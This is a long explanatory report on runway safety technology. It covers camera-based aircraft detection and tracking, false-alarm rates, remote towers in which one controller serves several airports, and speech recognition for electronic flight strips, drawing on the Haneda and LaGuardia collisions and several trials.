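People also gave warnings in both accidents, but these didn't prevent the collisions either. The colleague in Tokyo's radar room saw on a display that the Coast Guard aircraft seemed to be entering the runway, but asked whether the airliner would go around, and the airliner looked normal to the tower controller. In New York, one of the firefighters heard "stop stop stop" on the tower frequency but didn't know who it was for until he heard the truck's call sign. He then saw that they were already on the runway. An automatic alert that doesn't identify the aircraft or vehicle in danger could cause the same delay of a few seconds.

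### What a camera-based detector could have changed

There is little reason to think that a learned model watching the runway through cameras would have prevented the collision at Haneda. The existing system had found the aircraft within seconds, so the model would mostly have repeated what the tower's displays already showed. It could not have supplied the missing alert sound, procedure or training.

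A camera might have helped indirectly by making the warnings more believable. If it had shown exactly where an aircraft's nose was, the designers could have used a smaller safety margin, which would have produced fewer false warnings. It would not have removed the warnings that go off during normal operations, because those depend on what the controller has planned, and the detector would have added false alarms of its own.

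Darkness makes this benefit uncertain. The airliner's crew did not see the Coast Guard aircraft until just before impact. Its lights visible from behind were all white, and it was standing among white runway lights. In March 2025 the JTSB parked an aircraft of the same type on a runway at another airport on a moonless night, with the lighting set as it was at Haneda, and filmed it from a small plane and a helicopter. Investigators also tried red aircraft lights and moved the aircraft away from the centreline. A tower camera has a different angle, but a detector trained mostly on daylight pictures could still miss an aircraft among the lights.

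LaGuardia is the better case for a camera, because tracking the trucks was the step that failed. A camera with a clear view might have separated vehicles whose radar echoes merged. The airport's surveillance cameras recorded the trucks and the red lights, and the NTSB used the footage to reconstruct the accident. Reconstructing an accident from footage is much easier than detecting seven vehicles in real time, at night and in light rain, when large trucks may be hiding each other. Transponders would have solved the same problem more simply, by identifying each vehicle, but a camera can also detect vehicles without transponders.

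Neither a camera nor a transponder would have prevented the late warning. The earliest sign of danger at LaGuardia was the clearance, given when the airliner was already about to land. Software that compared the clearance with the airliner's position could have warned the controller before the truck moved, though there were only three seconds in which to do so. At Haneda, similar software could have distinguished the incursion from a routine entry by comparing the instruction to stop at C5 with the aircraft's movement past that point. Both comparisons need the content of the controller's instructions, which must come from the radio or an electronic record because video doesn't capture it.

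A remote tower could make controllers more likely to notice an alert, because software can draw it over the runway on the main screen. The Haneda controller was watching the airliner come in, so a marker on the aircraft waiting in its path would have been close to where the controller was looking. But if the marker came from a video detector instead of radar and transponder data, a dirty lens or frozen camera could remove both the alert and the controller's view. The surveillance systems at Haneda and LaGuardia did not depend on what the controllers could see through the window.

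## Computer vision that watches the runway: Heathrow and the SAFER project

Software tracking the fire trucks at LaGuardia by camera would have had to find each truck in the image, follow it from frame to frame, and work out its position on the airfield. Researchers have established methods for all three steps, but have tested them mostly on pedestrians and road traffic, where objects are much closer to the camera than at an airport.

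### From a picture to labelled boxes

A video frame is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A learned detector is usually a neural network that passes this grid through many layers of small calculations. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes such as wings and wheels. The network produces a box, a class such as "aircraft" or "vehicle", and a confidence score for many places in the picture. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, and where several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score. Lowering the threshold lets through more real objects but also more false ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls. TRUSTY's video detector covers aircraft, vehicles and hazards, according to CORDIS.

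Some networks use segmentation, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. This gives the outline of an aircraft, so the software can check whether its tail is still over the runway.

Distance is a bigger problem at airports than on roads. The European standard for remote tower cameras, EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standard for Remote Tower Optical Systems* (ED-240A, 2018), includes an example of a medium-sized airliner approaching 11.4 kilometres from the camera, which it treats as a target seven metres wide and seven metres high when seen head-on. A 4K camera covering 60 degrees has 64 pixels per degree, so this aircraft would be just over two pixels wide. A person standing one kilometre away would be about seven pixels tall and two wide. So few pixels give a detector little information for telling an aircraft from a bird.

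Six such cameras, enough for a full circle, produce more than a billion pixels a second at 25 frames per second. Shrinking the images would make them easier to process but erase the smallest objects, so the system in *Real-time processing of high-resolution video and 3D model-based tracking for remote towers* (2019) used an attention mechanism to direct the detector within very large images. It ran on a single workstation. Its designers separated the tracking from the video display so that a fault in the tracker would not cut off the controller's view.

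### Linking boxes over time

A tracker links boxes across frames to establish whether the van at the runway's edge is the one that was waiting at the holding line a second ago. It predicts where each known object should be in the next frame, usually with a Kalman filter, a formula that weighs the predicted position against the new measurement. It then matches the predictions to the new boxes, choosing the set of pairs that fits best overall, based on position and sometimes on appearance. An unmatched box may start a new track. If a track goes unmatched for long enough, the tracker deletes it.

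The prediction can maintain a track through a short gap, such as when a van passes behind a parked aircraft, but longer gaps are harder. When two similar vehicles pass close to each other, the tracker may swap their labels, and a van without permission to cross could end up with the label of one that has it. Darkness can also cause errors. In EUROCAE's example of an aircraft taking off at night, only its lights stand out from the background, so the software finds a cluster of small objects and puts the box in the wrong place.

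A stationary object can also lose its tracking box. ED-240A defines the box for objects that are moving or have recently moved, and it lets controllers set how many seconds after the last movement the box disappears. The Coast Guard aircraft at Haneda stood on the runway for about 40 seconds before the collision. With a 30-second limit, its box would have disappeared about ten seconds before the airliner hit it. A learned detector, such as the 2019 system, can recognise an aircraft that isn't moving, but the display software could still remove the box if it applied the limit.

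### Matching video with radar and transponders

EUROCAE points out that cameras can hardly identify an individual aircraft unless they can read its registration. To get an aircraft's callsign, the software has to match the camera track with a position from radar or a transponder.

The software can locate an object on the ground by calculating the line from the camera through the object's pixels and finding where that line meets the surface of the airfield. The 2019 system used a 3D model of the airport for this and showed the result on a small map within the controller's view. The method is much more precise sideways than in depth. At 64 pixels per degree, one pixel is an angle of about 0.00027 radians. If the camera is 20 metres above the ground and a van is 1,500 metres away, placing the bottom of the van one pixel too high causes a distance error of roughly 1,500² ÷ 20 × 0.00027, or 30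 metres, which could put a waiting van on the wrong side of the holding line. A one-pixel error sideways moves the van by only 40 centimetres. A second camera at a different angle would correct much of the distance error.

A single camera can show the direction of an aircraft in the air but not reliably its distance. The software can instead convert the aircraft's transponder position into a point in the picture and look for a box nearby. Either way, it has to compare positions from the same moment. It then pairs the closest tracks, rejects any pair that is further apart than the likely errors can explain, and copies the callsign to the box.

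The unmatched tracks matter most for safety. A video track with no radar match may be a deer, a van without a transponder, or a false detection. A radar track with no video match may mean that a building is hiding the aircraft, the detector has missed it, or the camera has frozen. At LaGuardia, a camera might have produced seven boxes where the surface display showed two targets, and strict one-to-one matching would have left five boxes unmatched. Software that treated unmatched boxes as errors would have discarded the information the radar lacked.

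### Heathrow's tower in the cloud

Heathrow's control tower is 87 metres high, and on 15 to 20 days a year it can disappear into low cloud while the runways below stay clear. Controllers then rely on radar to tell whether an aircraft has left the runway, so they leave more time between arrivals, which cuts the landing rate by 20%, according to NATS's *Challenging our digital tower assumptions* (2019). In January 2019, NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, began testing a camera system to recover those landings, using software called Aimee from the Canadian company Searidge Technologies.

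Aimee tracks each arriving aircraft and notifies the controller when it has left the runway. The controller then decides whether to clear the next aircraft to land. Vision Systems Design's *Trials conducted in UK on AI platform* (2019) describes cameras at ground level, below the cloud that surrounds the tower, so they do not have to see through it. The system also suits Heathrow because aircraft enter or leave its runways at 34 points, more than one person could watch at once.

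NATS described the trial as non-operational when announcing it. NATS planned to study more than 50,000 arrivals by March 2019, present the findings to the Civil Aviation Authority, and perhaps put the system into service that year. It expected to recover all the capacity lost to cloud. Even if the cloud lasted all day each time, this would add only three or four normal days' worth of landings a year, but they would come on the days when delays are worst, at an airport with little spare capacity.

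A year later Heathrow had 18 cameras on the tower and 20 along the airfield, according to Avionics International's *NATS Continues Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Low Visibility Procedures at Heathrow* (2020). Searidge had trained a segmentation network on archived footage from the airfield cameras, and NATS had analysed more than 40,000 arrivals on the northern runway. Andy Taylor, then NATS's chief digital solutions officer, said "the results are good" but gave no error rates. NATS planned to submit its analysis to the regulator later in 2020.

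The missing error rates make the trial hard to judge. If Aimee wrongly reports that an aircraft is still on the runway, the next arrival may have to go around, and the airport loses some of the capacity it hoped to gain. If it wrongly reports that the runway is clear, a controller whose view is blocked by cloud may let an airliner land before the one ahead has fully left the runway. An overall accuracy figure would combine these two errors, but a regulator would need a separate rate for each, as well as data on rare aircraft and unusual exits.

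Taylor also wanted to extend the system to fog, which differs from low cloud because it can hide the runway from the ground-level cameras too. In fog, controllers also have to keep aircraft further from the runway, because aircraft close to it can distort the radio beam that guides landings. Taylor hoped the software might eventually work when pilots can see only 75 metres along the runway.

Taylor told Future Airport that at NATS "we always deploy trained AI models that are closed", meaning that they cannot continue to learn in operation. Engineers can use past recordings to prepare a new version, but the version in use stays the same. This is safer because test results for a model that kept changing would soon be out of date. However, a closed model will repeat the same mistake with an unfamiliar aircraft until engineers replace it.

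Aimee did not enter service in 2019 as NATS had hoped. In *The Art of Intelligence in Digital Towers* (2023), Marco Rueckert, Searidge's vice president of technology, still described the Heathrow system as on trial and wrote that it could "potentially" provide 20% more landing capacity on low-visibility days. It is unclear whether controllers have since used it to space live arrivals. NATS's product page *Digital Towers* names Paris-Orly, Farnborough and Manchester as airports that have added digital views to a conventional tower, but doesn't mention the Heathrow trial.

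### SAFER and the fog tests

SAFER, an Austrian research project that ran from November 2022 to October 2025, had a broader aim than the Heathrow trial. Its researchers wanted to combine video with radar, flight plans and radio conversations between controllers and pilots, so that software could find distant objects reliably enough to raise safety alerts. FFG's *SAFER*, the project's record at Austria's research funding agency, describes existing object indicators as "far from reliable and accurate" enough for safety-critical decisions. Frequentis, which makes remote towers, led the project, and the Austrian Institute of Technology, Graz University of Technology and Vienna Airport took part, according to ATC Network's *FREQUENTIS leads artificial intelligence research project to enhance remote digital tower safety*.

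The researchers also planned to reduce the work of marking training pictures by hand and to compare their methods with conventional ways of combining sensor data. The published results cover much less than the plan. Frequentis' *Successful pilot project with Responsible Annotation Services* reports that a specialist firm marked aircraft in pictures from Vienna Airport and wrote a manual to keep the marking consistent. It says the new model "significantly outperformed comparable approaches", but doesn't name those approaches or give the size of the improvement. It gives no separate results for night, fog or small objects.

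It is also unclear how far the team got in combining the sensors. *Multimodal Domain Adaptation for Enhancing Airplane Detection and Tracking*, an undated student project at TU Graz, proposes adding radar data, text and tower communications to airport video. It lists transponder data and several existing vision models as "to be investigated". Without a published fusion method and results, we cannot tell whether SAFER's extra modalities improved on video alone.

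The project did help fund a detailed study of fog. Kirillova, Mirza and colleagues (2024), in *Into the Fog*, added artificial fog to MOT17, a standard collection of videos for testing trackers, and measured how well five trackers could follow pedestrians. To do this, they estimated how far away each pixel was and mixed its colour with that of the fog. The share of an object's light that gets through is

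T = 0.05^(D/V)

where D is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. At a distance equal to the visibility, 5% gets through. At half that distance, 22% does.

The table shows each tracker's HOTA score out of 100, which combines how well the tracker finds objects with how consistently it links them over time. The visibility limits apply to the outdoor scenes, and the fog is equally thick throughout the picture.

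| Tracker | Clear | Under 100 m | Under 50 m | Under 20 m | Under 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCenter | 85 | 83 | 79 | 51 | 27 |
| ByteTrack | 79 | 78 | 75 | 58 | 28 |
| FairMOT | 75 | 73 | 66 | 39 | 13 |
| Tracktor++ | 66 | 56 | 41 | 19 | 9 |
| CenterTrack | 60 | 58 | 48 | 29 | 12 |

Different trackers performed best in clear weather and in thick fog. ByteTrack's performance fell the least in fog, possibly because it keeps boxes with low confidence scores and checks whether they fit an existing track. A shape too faint to be trusted on its own can then continue the track of an aircraft that was clearly visible a moment earlier. This helps less with an object that first appears in fog, because it has no earlier track to continue.

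Fog reduced tracking performance mainly by causing missed detections. When ByteTrack found a pedestrian in the thickest fog, it placed the box almost as accurately as in clear weather. The number of times it swapped one person's label for another's fell from 389 to 79, because it was tracking far fewer people. An airport that judged a tracker only by box accuracy or label swaps could therefore conclude that fog did no harm.

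These results are for pedestrians in artificial fog, so the scores would differ at an airport. The formula is more useful there because it depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility. At 550 metres' visibility, a camera one kilometre from an aircraft would receive 0.4% of the aircraft's light, while a camera 150 metres away would receive 44%. This strongly supports placing cameras at the runway exits, as NATS did at Heathrow. At 75 metres' visibility, even the closer camera would receive only 0.25%. Bright aircraft lights would remain visible for longer, but Taylor's goal looks very ambitious for ordinary cameras.

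Kirillova and colleagues also note that people can still follow objects in very thick fog where the trackers fail. If that holds at airports, a tracker would be least useful in thick fog, when controllers most need help.

### What ED-240A requires of a tracker

Tracking is optional under ED-240A, as it is under the FAA's requirements. EUROCAE does set rules for manufacturers that offer it, but leaves most of the numbers to the airport's service provider or its controllers:

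| Property | Rule in ED-240A |
|---|---|
| Objects, areas and starting distance | The service provider decides |
| Tolerated gaps in a track | The service provider decides |
| New measured positions | More than one per second |
| Delay before a box appears | Controllers judge whether it is acceptable |
| Boxes on unwanted objects | Controllers judge whether the number is acceptable |
| Time before a stationary object loses its box | Controllers decide |
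| Light and weather for these requirements | Daylight, with at least 20 kilometres of visibility |

In one example in the standard, the system has to start tracking a light aircraft on final approach at 2,000 metres. It may lose the aircraft for up to three seconds once every 10 seconds, and for three to five seconds once every 30 seconds. EUROCAE stresses that these are only sample values. Gaps that long would be acceptable for a box that helps a controller find an aircraft, but a light aircraft at 70 knots covers about 180 metres in five seconds, which is a long way for a system meant to warn of collisions.

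EUROCAE sets no numerical limit on unwanted boxes because they vary so much in size, place and duration. A provider could still count only those on the runway, where a flickering box is more serious than on a distant road. Having a panel of controllers watch a recording of a typical day is unlikely to reveal how they will react after a year of unwanted boxes.

EUROCAE deliberately set easy weather conditions for the tests, reasoning that nobody can test every kind of weather and that a system that fails on a clear day will probably fail in worse weather. A pass therefore provides no evidence about performance at night or in fog or rain. None of the tracking requirements concerns training data, so a fixed-rule motion detector and a neural network undergo the same tests. The standard's chapter on availability and failure warnings does not apply to the optional tracker, so a controller could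 mistake a tracker that had stopped working for one that had found nothing.

EUROCAE has since replaced ED-240A twice. The first revision, *ED-240A Ch.1* (2021), simplified the technical requirements for tracking, explained the limits of detecting motion from video alone, and updated the rules for adding other sensors. Providers now also describe typical situations so that manufacturers can tune their systems to produce fewer unwanted boxes. The current version, *ED-240B* (2023), covers video tracking, other surveillance sensors and recording.

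### False alarms on a quiet runway

When software turns a detector's boxes into alerts, an unwanted box on the runway becomes a false alarm. Suppose that a detector checks the runway once a second, day and night, and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting something that isn't there. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, the controller would get about 8.6 false alarms, or 3,154 a year. If there is one real incursion a year and the detector finds it, about 1 alert in 3,150 is real, a precision of 0.03%, even though the detector is right in 99.99% of its checks of an empty runway. The controllers at Haneda had stopped relying on a warning system that was probably much better than this.

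One remedy is to raise an alert only after several detections in a row. How much this helps depends on why the detector makes mistakes. If each error is unrelated to the last, as with random noise in the picture, the chance of two in a row is 1 in 100 million. But a shadow or wet patch that causes one false detection will probably still be there a second later, so the last column of the table assumes that each false detection has an 80% chance of happening again at the next check.

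| Detections needed in a row | Extra delay | False alarms a year if errors are unrelated | False alarms a year if errors tend to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3,154 | 3,154 |
| 2 | 1 second | 0.3 | 2,523 |
| 3 | 2 seconds | 0.00003 | 2,018 |
| 10 | 9 seconds | Practically none | 423 |

If errors were unrelated, requiring three detections in a row would produce one false alarm in about 32,000 years. No real detector is that good, and a manufacturer quoting that figure would be relying on the assumption that errors are unrelated rather than on evidence. If errors repeat, requiring even ten detections in a row leaves more than one false alarm a day. Checking all 25 frames each second would shorten the delay but add little new evidence, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

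The delay in the table is also a minimum, because a single miss restarts the count. A detector that finds a real truck in 90% of its checks would need 3.7 checks on average to get three detections in a row, compared with 1.1 to get one. At Haneda, a few seconds would hardly have mattered. At LaGuardia, waiting for three detections would have used up at least two of the seven seconds between an alert at the holding line and the collision, and waiting for ten would have delayed the alert until after the crash.

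Requiring radar to confirm each detection would filter out most shadows without a long wait. It would also filter out animals that the radar can't detect, and possibly the trucks at LaGuardia.

The software could instead use radar to decide when an object on the runway is dangerous. At an airport with 20 landings a day, it might raise alerts only during the two minutes before each landing. That would cut the checks from 86,400 to 2,400 a day and the false alarms from 3,154 to about 88 a year, with no added delay. But the controller would get no alert about a van in front of an aircraft taking off unless the software also covered departures, which would add false alarms.

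## One controller for several airports, with speech recognition as an aid

A remote digital tower for a single quiet airport adds the cost of cameras and data links and still needs its own controller. In 2019 the consultancy Copenhagen Economics concluded that remote tower centres save money only if they serve more than one airport, and that the full savings come only when one controller serves several airports at once. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, opposes this arrangement and quotes the finding in its *Remote Tower Provisional Policy* (2025) to explain why providers want it.

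*Safe Skies*, a position paper by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), describes three ways to staff a remote tower centre. In single mode a controller looks after one airport. In sequential mode the controller can switch between airports but serves only one at a time. In multiple mode, the one that controllers and pilots dispute, the controller serves two or more airports simultaneously.

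SESAR Joint Undertaking's *The multiplier effect of SESAR remote towers* puts the limit for one controller at two airports with 15,000 to 40,000 movements (landings and take-offs) a year, or three with fewer than 15,000. It estimates that this arrangement needs up to 25% fewer controllers for the same traffic. Pairing airports saves less than half the staff because busy airports have to go back to separate controllers. Kongsberg, which supplies Norway's remote tower cameras, also mentions easier recruitment in *Remote towers a new standard for air traffic management*.

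### Two airports, one person's attention

Suppose two airports each handle 10,000 movements a year, or about 27 a day, and open for 16 hours a day. If a movement occupies the controller for five minutes, each airport needs attention 14% of the time, and both need it at once 2% of the time, or about 20 minutes a day. Timetables bunch flights together, so the real overlap is probably longer. In those minutes, the controller may have to watch a landing at one airport while a van waits to cross the runway at the other.

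IFATCA cites laboratory research in which people could attentively track only about four moving objects. Two quiet airports will rarely have four aircraft moving at once, but a few light aircraft practising landings and a vehicle or two would reach that limit. IFATCA also points to the Haneda collision, where the controller had only one airport to watch.

When one controller handles several airports, both separate and coupled radio frequencies can cause confusion. If each airport keeps its own frequency, pilots at one can't hear pilots at the other, so two may call at the same moment, and the controller may answer on the wrong frequency. If the provider couples the frequencies, pilots at both airports hear every transmission and can wait their turn, but a pilot may act on an instruction meant for the other airport. That risk is greatest when flights have similar call signs and the runways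 have the same number. According to IFATCA, the SESAR Joint Undertaking prefers coupled frequencies and recommends naming the airport in every transmission, which makes each one longer.

The controller's desk can also cause confusion. *Investigating the Safety-Relevance of Limited Distinctive Features* (Meyer and Fricke, 2016) examines what happens when several airports share one set of equipment with little to tell them apart.

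When traffic rises, the controller can hand one airport to a colleague. According to ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2023), supervisors in European trials received a notification when a controller's expected workload was becoming critical. They asked whether the controller wanted help and used a planning tool to find someone free. A Polish controller said that the supervisor's help kept the strain "neither too high nor too low". IFATCA reports that workload in these trials rose for a few minutes while the receiving controller built up a picture of the traffic, and that splitting the display caused a temporary loss of situational awareness. Supervisors also found it hard to split the airports in time. A handover therefore demands extra attention when controllers are already busiest, unless the supervisor starts it well before the peak.

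Counting flights is a crude way to predict that peak. The technology company Indra found in simulations for Norway that controllers have to watch a light aircraft more closely than a scheduled flight. An airport without a parallel taxiway also creates more work, because aircraft have to taxi along the runway.

### A moose on the runway

Safety assessors often identify hazards in workshops, where the result depends on who takes part. In *An Empiric Approach to Risk Assessment of Human Error in Multi Remote Tower*, Meyer, Peukert and colleagues (2019) staged the hazards in a simulator to find out which ones mattered. Controllers had to deal with a car or a moose on the runway, or a light aircraft entering their airspace without permission. They also had to find a helicopter behind the main view and press the right emergency or frequency button. During the runs, the researchers asked them about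 the wind, the position of an aircraft or the air pressure setting for pilots' altimeters.

Each controller worked with one airport and with two, and the researchers compared the reaction times:

ΔRT = RT (two airports) − RT (one airport)

The researchers treated a significant shift in reaction time, in either direction, as a sign that the controller was compensating for something. A slower controller might be taking extra care because of uncertainty, and a faster one might feel challenged and hurry. They also checked whether reaction times were related to errors. Measuring both is more informative than counting errors alone, because controllers can avoid errors for a while by slowing down. However, the Mann-Whitney test they chose is designed for comparing separate groups of people, so it loses some of the benefit of comparing each controller with themselves.

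The team ran the experiment in December 2017 and September 2018. Self-rated workload did not differ significantly between one airport and two, yet the controllers found multiple mode stressful and said it took more scanning and mental effort. In the second round, controllers made only one error on the question about the air pressure setting. Some controllers did not respond to the car or the moose as the test required, because they thought neither would ever appear without notice. This makes the results harder to interpret, and it is a little worrying because a real runway incursion comes without notice.

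A larger simulation followed in May and June 2019. *Multi Remote Tower Validation* (Meyer and Peukert, 2020) describes 63 trials of 80 minutes at Sundsvall, with six controllers qualified for both Sundsvall and Örnsköldsvik. A controller handling both airports had six scheduled flights, one light aircraft and one ground vehicle. Average workload rose from about 1 ("under-utilized") to 2 ("relaxed") on a five-point scale. The controllers were less bored and did better on an alertness test. They also double-checked wind and pressure readings and worked more slowly on safety-critical tasks, which Meyer and Peukert attribute to the unfamiliar setting.

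These results support combining two very quiet airports, where boredom may be as much of a problem as overload. They provide little evidence about busier airports, and they come from research staff at LFV, the provider whose concept was being tested. The trials total 84 hours. Even if no dangerous errors occurred in that time, the true rate could be as high as one per 28 hours, at the 95% confidence level.

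Other simulations have also been small. *Assessment of Human Performance in Multiple Remote Tower Operations* (Hamann, Jakobi and colleagues, 2019) tested seven controllers with three airports each, and *Human Performance Assessment of a Single Air Traffic Controller Conducting Multiple Remote Tower Operations* (Kearney, Li and colleagues) studied five controllers. In a simulation of three Hungarian airports, one controller handled 30 movements an hour, most of them at Budapest. IFATCA quotes a participant who said there was still "a lot to develop and research further".

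### Learning to work from Braunschweig

Lack of practice complicates all these comparisons, because a controller who starts using a new desk and handling a second airport on the same day may struggle with either. *From Tower to Center* (Metz, Hagl and Jakobi, 2026), a training study for the new centre in Lower Saxony, Germany, gives some idea of how much the desk alone matters, because each participant handled only one airport. The study followed eight controllers from Braunschweig and five flight information officers from Emden, who tell pilots about traffic and weather but do not issue clearances, through four 45-minute simulator runs and a one-hour exam.

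After each run, the trainees rated their situational awareness and their trust in the system from 0 to 6. Between the first run and the exam, average situational awareness rose from 4.4 to 5.0 in the Braunschweig group and from 4.3 to 5.5 in the Emden group. Average trust rose from 3.0 to 3.5 in Braunschweig and from 4.8 to 5.3 in Emden. None of these changes was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few trainees. The paper reports identical test statistics for awareness and trust, which may be a copying error.

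The Emden officers, all straight from training, trusted the system significantly more at the exam than the Braunschweig controllers, who had held their licences for ten years on average. The study did not compare trust with the equipment's reliability, so higher trust is not necessarily better. But if experienced controllers still have only moderate trust in the system after five runs with one airport, an hour's practice before a test with three airports is probably too little.

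### Norway's live trial

Norway appears to be the only country where a regulator has approved multiple mode for regular traffic, and only as a trial. *Digital towers*, from Avinor, the state company that runs most Norwegian airports, lists four approved pairs of airports: Rørvik and Namsos, Mehamn and Hasvik, Vardø and Berlevåg, and Røst and Svolvær. The trial began on 10 February 2026 and was due to run until the end of September. No evaluation seems to be public yet.

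Flight information officers staff the desks in Bodø. The trial is weaker evidence for air traffic control because these officers don't have to decide whether an aircraft may land or a second one may enter the runway. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes the airports as mostly small and medium-sized, with 5,000 to 10,000 movements a year. A supervisor assigns airports to desks, and an officer can pass one to a colleague when work increases. Avinor set criteria for when officers may start and stop combining airports.

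Avinor calls itself the first in the world to do this, according to ATC Network's *Avinor starts multiple airport operations trials*. But in an earlier small live trial, one person in Bodø provided flight information to Røst airport and the Værøy heliport simultaneously, according to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Remote tower for two low-density airports*.

EASA wrote in its 2023 guidance that "no operational implementation of this concept exists", but considered the available information sufficient to support safe implementation. IFATCA's technical committee could not find the documents behind a similar EASA claim from 2017. The US FAA's 2024 requirements cover only centres serving a single airport.

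### Objections from controllers and pilots

IFATCA has opposed multiple mode since 2014, with a policy that employers should not require controllers to serve more than one airport at a time. In 2025 its technical committee proposed replacing this policy with a statement that IFATCA "currently does not support" the practice because too little is known about its hazards. The committee worried that a flat refusal would exclude controllers from the discussions in which providers and regulators design the system. A task force had already proposed a systematic search for hazards (IFATCA, 2024).

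Providers can respond to the new wording with evidence, which could in principle settle the matter. Avinor says the trial itself will test how people, procedures and technology work together, with continuous evaluation alongside the regulator and the regional airline Widerøe. IFATCA would presumably prefer more of that evidence before passengers are involved. IFATCA also asked EASA to stay aligned with ICAO's requirements so that remote towers do not end up under a "two tier system". EASA replied only that it had noted the comment.

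Pilots' unions also reject multiple mode. IFALPA and ECA's *Remote Towers* (2025), a joint paper by the international and European pilots' associations, calls for more experience and scientific grounding, especially on human performance. But the associations accept sequential mode, which they regard as a form of single mode.

The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank that campaigns for remote towers in the United States, proposes similar centres in *Advancing remote air traffic control tower deployment in the United States*. Controllers there would qualify for several airports but handle only one at a time. The foundation expects this to use scarce controllers more productively and let them work where they want to live. It also argues that the technology improves situational awareness and so reduces workload and stress. The Lower Saxony study offers little support for that argument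 because it did not compare the remote desk with a conventional tower.

The pilots' second objection applies even to the Reason Foundation's plan. An airliner normally carries enough fuel to reach an alternate airport if it can't land at its destination, and international planning rules assume that the two airports are independent. If one centre serves both and has to close, the crew may lose air traffic services at both, which is a common-cause failure. Manufacturers typically offer three independent communication lines, but IFALPA and ECA reply that spare lines don't help if the centre itself closes. They want regulators to ban alternates that share a centre with the destination unless there is a procedure that gives the aircraft a runway without delay. They also want crews to know which centre controls which airport.

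Avinor expects multiple mode to help it cope better with disruption, presumably because one officer can cover for another. This doesn't answer the pilots' objection, since all 14 Norwegian airports depend on the centre in Bodø.

### From spoken words to a flight strip

A controller who tells a pilot to line up on the runway also has to record the instruction. Many towers use electronic flight strips for this, which are small touchscreen panels showing each flight's details and status. A controller with three airports has three columns of strips and looks away from the runways with each tap. Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues (2023), mostly from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tested software that fills in the strips from the controller's speech.

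When a controller says "Hello Lufthansa four tango november, line up runway three four," neural networks first turn the audio into words. The developers trained the system on about 200 hours of transcribed speech and 400 hours of untranscribed radio traffic, plus 4.5 hours recorded in their own laboratory. Radar and flight plans supply a list of the call signs the controller is likely to use, which makes the software less likely to pick a flight that isn't there. The system is an example of multimodal machine learning because it combines speech with these data.

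The next stage extracts the call sign, DLH4TN, and the command, "line up", from the words. The developers defined 80 types of command for tower controllers, 21 of which change something on the strips. As soon as the software recognises the call sign, it highlights it on the strip, even if the controller is still speaking. It then turns the "line up" symbol dark green. The controller has ten seconds to correct the entry with an electronic pen. After that, the system accepts it and the symbol turns light green.

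The usual measure for the first stage is the word error rate. It adds up the substituted words (S), missing words (M) and added words (A), and divides them by the number of words actually spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + M + A) ÷ N

The Lufthansa transmission has ten words. If the software drops "hello", writes "five" for the first "four" and adds "to" before "runway", it has made three errors, and the word error rate is 30%. Each error counts the same, but their effects are very different:

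| Single error | Word error rate | Effect on the strips |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello" missing | 10% | None |
| "To" added before "runway" | 10% | Probably none |
| "Line" missing | 10% | The software may not recognise the command |
| "Five" instead of "four" in the call sign | 10% | The command may go to another aircraft's strip |

If the speech recogniser gets a call sign wrong, two flight strips can be wrong at once. One shows an aircraft lining up that may still be at the gate, and the other shows an aircraft waiting when it is about to enter the runway. The pilots heard the correct call sign, so nobody on the radio will notice a problem. In multiple mode, the wrong strip may belong to another airport, in a column the controller isn't looking at. The list of expected call signs prevents many of these errors, but it can turn a misrecognised call sign into that of a real flight, which is harder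 to spot than a call sign that matches no flight.

### Ten controllers and three simulated airports

Five Austrian and five Lithuanian controllers tried the system at DLR's laboratory in Braunschweig in February and March 2022. After an hour's training, each worked two one-hour runs, one with speech recognition and one without, in alternating order. They controlled simulated versions of Vilnius, Kaunas and Palanga in clear daylight, with 23 flights and three ground vehicles per run. Each run included either a bird strike or a sick passenger.

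The table gives averages for the runs in which controllers used the system. The researchers later reprocessed the same recordings without time pressure and tested the second stage on transcripts corrected by hand.

| Measure | Live | Recordings, processed later | Hand-corrected transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 9.8% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Call signs recognised | 94.2% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
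| Wrong call signs | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Commands recognised | 82.9% | 91.8% | 96.0% |
| Wrong commands | 6.6% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

The live system did worse largely because the processor was overloaded. About 70% of its errors were missing words, compared with 36% when the researchers processed the recordings later. Training data mattered as well. The developers had 3.6 hours of Lithuanian controllers' speech from the laboratory but only 0.9 hours of Austrian speech, and the live word error rate was 6.8% for the Lithuanians and 12.8% for the Austrians.

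The software recognised call signs more accurately than its word error rate would suggest. If one word in ten were wrong at random, it would get all five words of a typical call sign right only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. It recognised 94% because radar and flight plan data helped it identify them. But the controllers made about 120 transmissions an hour, so a 2.4% error rate means roughly three wrong call signs an hour.

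The workload results conflict. The p-value in the last column is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large in that direction if speech recognition had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Measure | Without speech recognition | With speech recognition | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire after the run (NASA-TLX) | 38.9 | 43.1 (worse) | 0.02 |
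| Average workload after the run (Bedford scale, 1 to 10) | – | 0.9 points higher (worse) | 0.001 |
| Workload rating every five minutes (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.0 (better) | 0.15 |
| Time to sort a deck of cards as a side task | 395 seconds | 364 seconds (better) | 0.24 |

The abstract reports workload reductions and better usability "with p-values below 0.25", a very lenient threshold. The two measures that count against the system have much stronger statistical support. Ohneiser and colleagues argue that future trials should rely more on measurements taken during the task than on ratings given afterwards. This is reasonable, because controllers often blamed their workload on the unfamiliar airports, and memory is unreliable after a long hour. But the card-sorting results are not very convincing either, because controllers were 19% slower in their first run than in their second, which makes the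 effect of practice about twice that of speech recognition.

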